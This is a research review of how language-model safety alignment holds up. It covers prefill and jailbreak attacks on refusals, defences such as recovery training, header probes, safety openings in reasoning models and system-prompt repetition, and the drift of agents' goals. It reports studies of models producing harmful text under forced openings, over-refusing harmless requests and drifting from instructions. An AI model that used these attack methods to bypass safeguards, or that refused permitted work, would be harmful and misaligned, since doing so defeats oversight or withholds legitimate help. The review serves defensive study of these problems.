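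Both teams tested at depths of 40 tokens or less, where the models had been trained to recover. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that recovery training works less well against kinds of attack that the model didn't see in training. Their alternative, DeepRefusal, also trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening, but it interferes with the model's "refusal direction", a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies refusals. During training, the researchers erase this pattern at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the model has to learn to refuse even when the pattern is missing. DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

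### Teaching recovery through the prompt

A developer can also show a model how to recover by putting examples at the start of the context, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of example in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. The assistant refuses a harmful request immediately in the first kind, while in the second it seems to agree, then says "however" and refuses. The table shows attack success on the AdvBench benchmark, with the first six tokens of the reply already in place and another model as judge.

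| Model | No examples | Plain refusals | Refusals after "however" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 84.8% |

Plain refusals show a model how to start a reply, so they don't help once the reply has started. The "however" examples show it how to change course, and they worked far better in most models. But their effect depends on the kind of request. On SorryBench, a broader benchmark, they left Vicuna-7B's rate unchanged at about 68%. They also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests, and larger models were no better in this respect.

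Xue and colleagues also found a measurement problem that affects much of this research. Searching replies for refusal phrases can overstate how often attacks succeed, because a reply can lack those phrases and still contain nothing harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B without examples, the phrase search gave an attack success rate of 73.1%, while the judging model gave 22.9%.

### Pushing down unsafe text at every position

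Another common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It trains the model to make the safe reply more likely, and the unsafe one less likely, than under a fixed reference model. DPO allows the same shortcut even though its loss covers the whole unsafe reply, because a reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Lowering one early token's log-probability by 10 therefore reduces the total as much as lowering those of 100 tokens by 0.1 each.

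In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether changing the order of the training pairs would make the effect go deeper. They started with three models that had their safeguards removed. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard based on whether the model's own reply was closer to the safe or the unsafe example. They then trained each model in three stages, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, they used the current model as the new reference.

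To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe replies and computed how much safety training had suppressed each token:

$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the model's probabilities for token *t* of the unsafe reply before and after safety training. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the first method and about 8,000 times less likely with the second. Replacing the reference model may partly explain the difference. After each replacement, earlier suppression no longer counts toward the training objective, so training has to lower the probability of something else.

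Kumar and colleagues also tested replies that already began harmfully:

| Model | No safety training | Standard DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

These gains are real but much smaller than the change in suppression might suggest. Suppression measures how unlikely the model is to produce one particular unsafe reply, and a model can avoid that reply and still write a different harmful answer. The replies used in the measurement also came from the same collection as the training data, and training had taught the model to make such text less likely. Still, the curriculum caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, and scores on two tests of general ability changed by about three points at most. When the researchers applied it to the original models, which still had their safeguards,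 there was little left to improve.

### Five hundred tokens into a harmful answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the test from dozens of tokens to thousands. They collected harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, started the model's reply with the first part of each, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. When the reply started with 500 harmful tokens, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark. After recovery training, it refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time.

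Qi and colleagues' recipe trains the model to turn back only within the first 100 tokens. The model still refuses about half the time at 500 tokens, which suggests that it learned something more general than a habit tied to particular positions. But that rate is far below the near-perfect results at 40 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training mostly moves the point of failure deeper into the reply.

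As in Xue and colleagues' tests, a missing refusal phrase doesn't prove that the continuation was harmful. A model may trail off, or refuse after more than 50 tokens. The figures are more reliable for comparing the two versions of Gemma than for estimating how much harm either would do.

Recovery training was also easy to undo. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary, harmless instructions, its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% within 50 training steps. A company that fine-tunes such a model for its own use could remove the protection without noticing, because the model may still refuse harmful requests at the start of a reply.

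Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model in 2025, had the same problem as the small open models. It refused less than 25% of the time with 100 harmful tokens in place.

### Putting the header back

Zhang and colleagues use the term "assistant header" for the few special tokens in a chatbot's input that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In ordinary safety training, refusals repeatedly come right after this header. The researchers suspected that the header itself had come to trigger the model's judgement of whether to refuse, and that it might also do so in the middle of a reply.

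Their first method uses the header to start a fresh reply at regular intervals:

1. After every 100 tokens or so, the system makes a temporary copy of the text so far.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and ends the reply.
4. If they don't, it deletes the copy, and the original reply continues as if nothing had happened.

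This method needs no training. With 500 harmful tokens in place, it raised Gemma's refusal rate from about zero to between 79.2% and 93.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose above 95%. All the harmful text was still there, but the model could refuse by starting a new response instead of breaking off mid-sentence. Its training had taught it to refuse only at the start of a response.

The method can only bring out refusals that the model has already learned. It worked less well on a DeepSeek-family model with weaker safety training. If every check uses all 20 tokens, the system also generates up to a fifth more text.

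### Reading the header instead

The second method looks at the model's hidden state instead of waiting for a refusal. The system again adds the header to a temporary copy, but generates nothing after it. It takes the hidden state *h* at a header token and passes it to a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum:

$$p(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. If the probability is too high, the system stops the reply. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time on conversations that Zhang and colleagues set aside for checking.

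How well the hidden states separate harmful from harmless conversations depends on where they are read. At the start of a reply, before the model had written anything, the two groups overlapped, probably because many of the harmful requests were disguised. As the reply got longer, the groups became easier to tell apart at the inserted header but harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token of the reply. So the model's internal state still contains a clear sign that the text is harmful long after its output has stopped showing any resistance.

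The next table compares the defences on Gemma-2-9B. The refusal rates cover four benchmarks, with 500 harmful tokens already in the model's reply. The last column gives false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. "Self-check" means asking the model whether its reply so far is harmful. Granite Guardian is a separate safety classifier from IBM.

| Defence | Harmful replies refused or stopped | False refusals, XSTest |
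|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-check | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Header put back | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The probe has the best figures in both columns, and it stayed near 100% in replies of up to 2,500 tokens. However, for the last four rows, the false-refusal column counts only replies that the added check flagged. Gemma refused 14.0% of these harmless questions by itself, and a probe that watches the output doesn't prevent those refusals.

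The probe stopped at most 1.8% of harmless replies on ordinary benchmarks in maths, coding and general knowledge. It also withstood later fine-tuning much better than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, it still caught over 99% of harmful replies at a depth of 100 tokens, and after fine-tuning on harmful data it caught about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four attacks that change only the user's request. On average, these succeeded more than half the time against unprotected Gemma and 2% of the time with the probe checking every 25 tokens. Recovery training did not help against one of them, AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. A disguised request can fool the model at the start, but the probe checks the answer, which is still harmful. None of the four attacks was designed to evade a probe, however.

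The probe is fast because the system has already processed the rest of the text. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, roughly the time it takes to generate one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to the generation time. A conventional safety classifier has to read the whole text, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

The probe only signals when to stop generating, so unlike a prefix, it does not steer the model or change its next-token predictions. A user may see some harmful text before the next check, and nothing guides the model towards a safer answer. Putting the header back is closer to steering, since it can cause the model to write a refusal, but it has no effect on the main reply unless a refusal appears. Both methods repeat the check at fixed intervals, so they do not depend on a lasting influence. The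 labels in Castillo and colleagues' model follow the same idea, since the system renews them about every two sentences.

### Newer models and access to the opening

Newer models have the same weakness as Llama-2 and Gemma. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models with downloadable weights, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and found every model family vulnerable. With all the openings available, the attacks succeeded on nearly every request for most of the leading models. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

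These figures describe a persistent attacker, because an attack counted as successful if any of 115 attempts at a request produced a harmful answer. Some models often failed under repeated asking even without a forced opening. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests this way. Two automatic judges both had to rate an answer as harmful, but nobody checked whether the information in it was correct.

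Models had become somewhat more resistant. A general phrase of agreement, the classic form of the attack, worked only about 20% of the time on average across six leading models. Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, resisted every opening in the standard set on a quarter of the requests, though openings written specifically for it were more successful. Several other reasoning models produced harmful text in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account of the header, because the start of the final answer is another place where a model has learned to refuse.

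For commercial models, the provider decides whether customers may write the start of a reply. Anthropic used to encourage this in its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which describes prefilling as a way to enforce a format such as JSON or to keep a role-played character consistent. Prefilling was never available with the models' extended reasoning mode, as a later version of the guide notes.

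Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in February 2026 without support for it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, which give no reason. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) confirms that the restriction also covers later Claude models, including those offered through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Struppek and colleagues found that several other providers still supported prefilling in early 2026.

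Removing prefilling blocks the most direct attack, but it doesn't make refusals less dependent on the first few tokens. An attack that gets the model to write a compliant opening on its own can still work. Providers can add further protection outside the model. For example, Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Removing prefilling also prevents businesses that build on these models from using it defensively to force a refusal opening.

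Rejecting prefilled replies also makes independent testing harder. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only closed model in the experiments described here, and outside researchers can't repeat the test on Claude models that reject prefills. Models with downloadable weights remain easy to test and attack this way. Whoever runs such a model controls the start of every reply and can switch off any probe, so the only protection left is what training built into the weights.

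## Short safety openings before long reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. A safety phrase at the start of that chain has to affect an answer that comes after all of it. The reasoning in between, which the model generates itself, may strengthen or weaken that effect.

### Changing one word and keeping the rest

Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how long an opening affects the reasoning that follows, although they measured the reasoning's length, not its safety. They used three small models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". Reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" is much longer, even when the researchers supply the word.

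The first word might affect the length of the reasoning only by changing the sentences right after it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", cut it off after 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens, changed only the first word, and let the model continue. The table shows how much shorter the rest of the reasoning became when the new first word was "To". GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

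| Test and model | 50 tokens kept | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 77% | 73% | 71% |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 64% | 55% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 61% | 53% | 52% | 49% |
| MATH-500, Qwen-1.5B | 61% | 48% | 45% | 41% |
| MATH-500, Qwen-7B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| MATH-500, Llama-8B | 31% | 29% | 26% | 24% |

At 200 tokens, the effect on GSM8K was still at least 80% as large as at 50 tokens. On MATH-500, it was two thirds to three quarters as large. It was much weaker on coding problems, where the remaining reasoning shrank by only 5% to 13% at 200 tokens. The opposite swap made the reasoning longer, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by no more than three points at 200 tokens, so the edit didn't shorten the reasoning simply by disrupting the models.

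Because the other 199 tokens were identical, the difference must come from the first token's direct influence. A rough comparison on logic puzzles suggests that the text in between also matters. Starting with "First" instead of "Okay" made the whole reasoning 69% to 83% shorter. Replacing "Okay" with "First" only after 200 tokens had been generated made the rest 28% to 42% shorter. Direct influence at that distance therefore seems to account for about half of the full effect.

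This influence was concentrated in a tenth of the positions, which accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference the first word made to the models' predictions. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96% on the two maths tests. Blocking it at every third position reduced the gap less, even though that affected more of the text. An average measure such as Xiang's prompt offset could easily miss an influence concentrated at so few positions.

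These results don't show that a safety instruction would be as durable. "Okay" isn't an instruction, all three models learned from the same teacher, and 200 tokens are a small part of a long chain of thought.

### Training a model to begin with safety

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of the same DeepSeek models to start their reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The training covered only the eight tokens of this phrase and left the rest of the reasoning free. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they added solved maths problems to protect its ability to reason. Training took 4.1 minutes for the smaller model and 1.5 minutes for the larger one.

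The first four rows of the table give the percentage of harmful replies, and the last three give accuracy. StrongReject and BeaverTails are collections of harmful requests. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
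| PAIR attack | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
| Compliant opening already in place | 26.2 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| MATH-500 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 54.6 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 46.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

The training mostly reduced reasoning scores only slightly, though the larger model lost 6.4 points on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point drop there is a single problem. Jeung and colleagues tried five attacks, and the training helped least against the one that puts a compliant phrase where the safety phrase would go.

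The trained model often repeated the safety phrase, although training had taught it to write the phrase only at the start. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote it 1.71 times per request on StrongReject and more than eight times under the PAIR attack, compared with 0.22 times per problem on MATH-500. The repetition probably makes the method safer, but it also weakens the evidence that a single opening lasts through a long chain of reasoning.

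A version without training is a better test of that. Jeung and colleagues inserted the phrase once at the start of the reasoning. Harmful replies on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 14.8% in the smaller model and from 37.3% to 9.8% in the larger one. A similar phrase at the end of the reasoning worked much worse, leaving harmfulness 30.4 and 18.1 points higher. If distance were the main problem, the phrase closer to the answer should have worked better.

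More forceful openings reduced harmful replies further but lowered accuracy much more. When the researchers trained the larger model to begin with "I think it's a harmful request", harmful replies on BeaverTails fell to 2.7%, but accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 47.6%. The model sometimes abandoned ordinary maths problems because it had already called them harmful.

### Does the effect reach the answer?

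*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested the same inserted phrase on four newer models and scored only the final answers. It also tested two methods that add reminders during the reasoning. PSR makes the model stop and reflect at regular intervals, and SafeRemind inserts a warning when the model seems close to a decision. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

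| Model | No addition | Phrase at the start | PSR | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 |

With the opening phrase, all four models gave fewer harmful answers. The reminders rarely worked better than the single phrase, which suggests that fading isn't what limits the phrase's effect. But the models also refused more harmless requests, and for Phi-4 that increase was twice as large as the gain in safety. Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use.

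Their explanation is that the models usually decide early whether to refuse. They stopped the reasoning partway and had the model write eight answers from that point. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse. A simple classifier could predict the outcome from the hidden state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Later changes of direction in the text mostly had no measurable effect on the answer, and neither did forcing the model to think for longer. A safety phrase at the start may therefore need to hold only until the model has decided.

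How early that happens depends on the model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" about it. When the reasoning began with the model itself "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the model almost always gave a harmful answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually. That may be why the opening phrase had so little effect when Ri and colleagues tested that model.

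### Retests of SAFEPATH

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested the trained version in *First Token Matters* and confirmed that it was safer. Harmful replies on StrongReject fell to 6.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.6% in the 8-billion-parameter one. But refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 13.2% to 54.8% in the 7-billion model and from 5.2% to 74.8% in the 8-billion one. Tests of maths accuracy don't detect this increase, because maths problems seldom look dangerous.

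*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also reports that over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.6% to 41.2%. The model refused every harmful request stated explicitly in a long text, but when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces, 18% of its replies were unsafe. An opening can prompt a model to consider safety before it has worked out what is dangerous.

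Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, found that training a model to use the phrase had almost no effect. In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, harmful replies on StrongReject fell only from 54.0% to 51.4%, and over-refusal stayed at 0.4%. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. With only 400 examples, this may have been too weak to teach the habit. They also trained Qwen3-8B to use the phrase, with a larger set of prompts. Its average rate of harmful replies and over-refusals was 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for their own method on the same model.

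Yang, Yu and colleagues also found that the exact phrase matters less than its position. Forcing the single word "Safety" at the start of the reasoning reduced harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in the larger model, while the full phrase reduced them to 10.5%. They then trained a soft prefix of one vector, which reduced harmful replies to 2.2% when placed at the start of the reasoning. With the same training but placed before the user's request, it left them at 41.9%, slightly worse than with no prefix. The requests were short, so decay can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that these models almost always begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", and a signal in the hidden states that accompanies refusal drops sharply when they do.

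### Correcting the reasoning as it goes

A fixed phrase is less reliable under attack. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason about images as well as text. On average, attacks succeeded 44.0% of the time without a defence and 31.8% with the SAFEPATH phrase at the start. The paper's own method, SafeThink, uses a separate classifier to check each reasoning step. When a step looks unsafe, SafeThink inserts "Wait, think safely" and tries again. This reduced attack success to 5.3% with almost no loss of accuracy.

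SafeThink usually needed to intervene only in the first one to three steps, after which the reasoning stayed safe. This is consistent with early interventions affecting later reasoning largely through the generated text. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because SafeThink also uses a classifier to detect when a correction has failed.

An experiment in steering a model toward harm gives a rough idea of how much of the effect persists through the model's written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of a distilled Llama model to turn refusals into compliance. This worked 94% of the time when the model also wrote new reasoning under the change. When they removed the change and kept only the new reasoning, 48% of the effect remained. A safe opening might persist through the reasoning in a similar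 way, but they didn't test that.

### Safety reasoning throughout the chain

Developers can also train models on complete examples of safe reasoning, which should give them more to rely on than a phrase. The results depend heavily on the examples. In Yang, Yu and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on STAR-1's 1,000 selected examples reduced harmful replies on StrongReject to 0.3%, while SafeChain's 40,000 examples left them at 33.6%. STAR-1 also caused far less over-refusal than SAFEPATH, 25.2% against 74.8%. On Qwen3-8B, however, STAR-1 caused more over-refusal than SAFEPATH, and the model trained on it gave unsafe replies 45% of the time in the test with scattered harmful aims.

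Lee and colleagues told each model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then trained the model on the refusals it wrote. When they removed the reasoning from these refusals before training, the average of the harmful-reply and over-refusal rates in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%. Training on the reasoning therefore seems to help, at least in that model. *SAVeR²* reports that rewarding safety reasoning also made the chain of thought safer in a 671-billion-parameter model, far larger than the others here.

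Such training can still mainly make a model refuse more often. Lee and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of only 1.2% in Qwen3-8B after their training. On Ri and colleagues' harder requests, the same method cut harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%.

### Failures near the end

Reasoning that starts safely can still end in a harmful answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the hidden states of several models. In poorly aligned models, the signal stayed strong through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3's thinking version, showed little or no drop. This is evidence against the idea that the opening alone determines the answer, though a refusal signal in the hidden states isn't the same as a decision to refuse.

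*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that longer harmless reasoning can also weaken a model's later refusal of a harmful request. But long reasoning doesn't make a model unsafe by itself. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with and without reasoning, and the three safest, two versions of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking, were all reasoning models.

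## System prompts over many turns of conversation

A conversation, unlike a chain of thought, includes text the model didn't write, and the system prompt has to remain effective despite it. Li and colleagues ran the first quantitative test of whether it does. Most of the later evidence, like theirs, concerns format, language, persona or business goals, and very little concerns safety rules.

### Two chatbots talking to each other

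Li and colleagues gave two copies of the same chatbot their own system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds, starting with a randomly chosen question. The copy playing the user might be told to respond with lots of joy, while the copy under test might be told to reply in French.

After the conversation was finished, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the tested copy answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. The probe never became part of the conversation, so testing round 3 couldn't affect round 4.

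The 100 system prompts covered five categories: multiple-choice answers, playing a character, format patterns, remembering certain facts, and languages. None was about safety. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually adopted the other speaker's instruction, though it had seen only messages written under that instruction. GPT-3.5 kept to its prompt better, with a drop of about 10%.

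This experiment doesn't separate decay from override. In another run, the copy playing the user had no system prompt, and Li and colleagues concluded that the rival instruction hadn't caused the drift. But a user without instructions still writes ordinary English, which works against an instruction to speak French or use an unusual format. Xiang's eight-turn French test has the same limitation. Measuring decay alone would require user messages that are neutral about the instruction.

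### Attention that falls in steps

Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. This differs from simple dilution, which predicts a smooth decline that depends only on total length. Yang and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 Medium followed such a curve closely.

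Part of the step pattern could be an effect of scale. Suppose the system prompt has 100 tokens, every message has 200, and the model attends equally to all of them. The prompt's share of attention then falls from 33% to 20% during the first reply, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% during the eighth, so it would look level during late replies even under simple dilution. However, a user message should lower the share about as much as a reply of the same length, so dilution can't produce sharp drops next to level stretches.

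Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The system prompt's token vectors point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. In a simplified transformer, everything the model writes by itself stays close to that cone, while user messages add new directions and widen it. This fits the stepwise drops in attention to the system prompt, but the proof leaves out parts of the network and compares the sizes of cones, not attention weights. One result guarantees that random user tokens will widen the cone to the whole space, but only after about four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is over 32,000 tokens, eight times its context window.

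The two teams may also have measured different things. GPT-2 was continuing a single text with no user turns, so drops between turns couldn't appear. That doesn't explain why attention fell smoothly within GPT-2's text but stayed level within a LLaMA2 reply. The models differ, and one head may not be typical of the rest. Measuring every head of one chat model, both in a long reply and in a conversation, would help settle this.

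Li and colleagues only hypothesize that falling attention to the system prompt causes drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy, a trained tendency to give socially desirable responses, may make drift worse. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) describes a later experiment by Dongre and colleagues in which direct attention to the system prompt also declined over a conversation. Altering the model's internal activity at the most relevant layers didn't restore its behavior, so lost attention may be only part of the cause.

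### Three repairs compared

Li and colleagues compared three ways to keep a system prompt in force, including *system-prompt repetition* and *classifier-free guidance*. System-prompt repetition inserts the prompt again before user messages, hidden from the user. Classifier-free guidance uses contrastive decoding to exaggerate the difference the system prompt makes.

*Split-softmax*, their own method, changes the attention weights directly. If the system prompt's tokens together receive a share π of the attention, the method raises that share to $\pi^k$, with *k* between 0 and 1. Each token's weight $\alpha_i$ becomes

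$$\alpha'_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With *k* = 0.5, a 10% share of attention becomes about 32%, and every other token loses about a quarter of its weight. A 1% share becomes 10%, so a tenfold fall in attention becomes roughly threefold. The method therefore slows dilution but does not stop it. In long texts, the boosted share falls at the same rate as with LaPA² at α = 1/2.

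Stronger versions of all three repairs lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To compare the methods fairly across rounds, Li and colleagues chose strengths at which each one lowered the MMLU score by about 0.5. They used one prompt from each category, in all 20 ordered pairs.

Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones, possibly because it can only amplify a difference that the prompt still makes. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late. For a given loss of MMLU accuracy, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two methods did. It also takes up no room in the context window, while repetition uses a lot. But developers who can reach a model only through an ordinary chat interface can't change its attention, so repetition is the practical choice for them,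 and commercial chatbots use such reminders.

### Earlier replies as examples

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 50 turns. In its benchmark, VerIFY, the first user message contains an instruction, ready-made question-and-answer pairs or dialogues fill the conversation, and a program checks whether the last reply follows the instruction. The researchers either left the earlier replies unchanged or edited them so that all obeyed the instruction or all broke it. Even the longest conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens.

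Across four Gemma and Llama 3 models, these earlier replies affected compliance more than the number of times the instruction appeared did. When all the earlier replies had broken the instruction, the model usually broke it too. When they had all obeyed it, the two smaller models often complied even if the conversation never mentioned it. The larger models relied more on the instruction itself. The earlier replies influence the model through the text of the conversation, which could also explain how Li and colleagues' chatbot picked up an instruction it had never seen.

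Robinette and colleagues then tested repairs. They made every earlier reply obey the instruction except one, five turns before the end. Whenever a reply broke the instruction, they applied a repair. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 27B's final replies that complied. "Safety-like" combines the benchmark's security and alignment rules.

| Repair | Style, 10 turns | 25 | 50 | Safety-like, 10 turns | 25 | 50 |
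|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 65.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Rewrite the bad reply | 84.6 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Repeat the instruction | 86.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the instruction | 89.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Fixed attention to the instruction | 83.1 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 76.2 |

Without a repair, compliance with style rules collapsed in longer conversations. Rewriting the bad replies to remove the bad examples helped little, while repeating the instruction, which added about 30 tokens, helped a great deal. If the rewriting worked as intended, a history of good replies wasn't enough to keep this model compliant without the instruction nearby. Compliance doesn't collapse in every model, though. In Gemma 7B, style compliance was 48% at 10 turns and 47% at 50.

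The last repair computes attention to the instruction separately and gives it 60% of the weight, no matter how long the conversation gets. It was the best method overall for Gemma 2 27B, but for Gemma 7B it reduced style compliance at 50 turns from 47% to 8%, mainly because the model often avoided answering.

### What the safety-like rules measure

The safety-like rules in VerIFY are mostly bans on words. A model might have to keep the password "green" out of its replies, or never use the words "bomb", "gun" or "knife". Half of the final questions are designed to draw out the forbidden word, such as "What is the opposite of love?" when the rule bans "hate". The other half are harmless requests, such as writing a poem about a happy bird.

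A model that had stopped following the ban on "hate" would probably still pass the harmless half. The 58% compliance at 50 turns may therefore be close to what the model would score with no instruction, which makes the flat figures weak evidence that safety rules last. A model is less likely to follow a style rule by accident. Few replies begin with "Indeed" unless someone has asked for it, so the score drops clearly when the model stops following that rule.

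In Gamage's experiment, by contrast, compliance with a ban on bullet points declined over the conversation, while a required incident number kept appearing. The two experiments used different models and different conversation histories, since Robinette and colleagues inserted a reply that broke the rule. Neither experiment tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests.

Reminders about a forbidden word can also backfire. One repair for Gemma 7B explained the mistake, showed a corrected reply and repeated the instruction. In 10-turn conversations, it reduced compliance with the safety-like rules from 61% to 44%. Robinette and colleagues think repeating the forbidden words made the small model more likely to use them.

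### Agents with competing goals

An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, can drift from a goal as well as from a style. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, and the models then received news articles and emails with arguments for another, such as profit. None contained a direct instruction to change goals.

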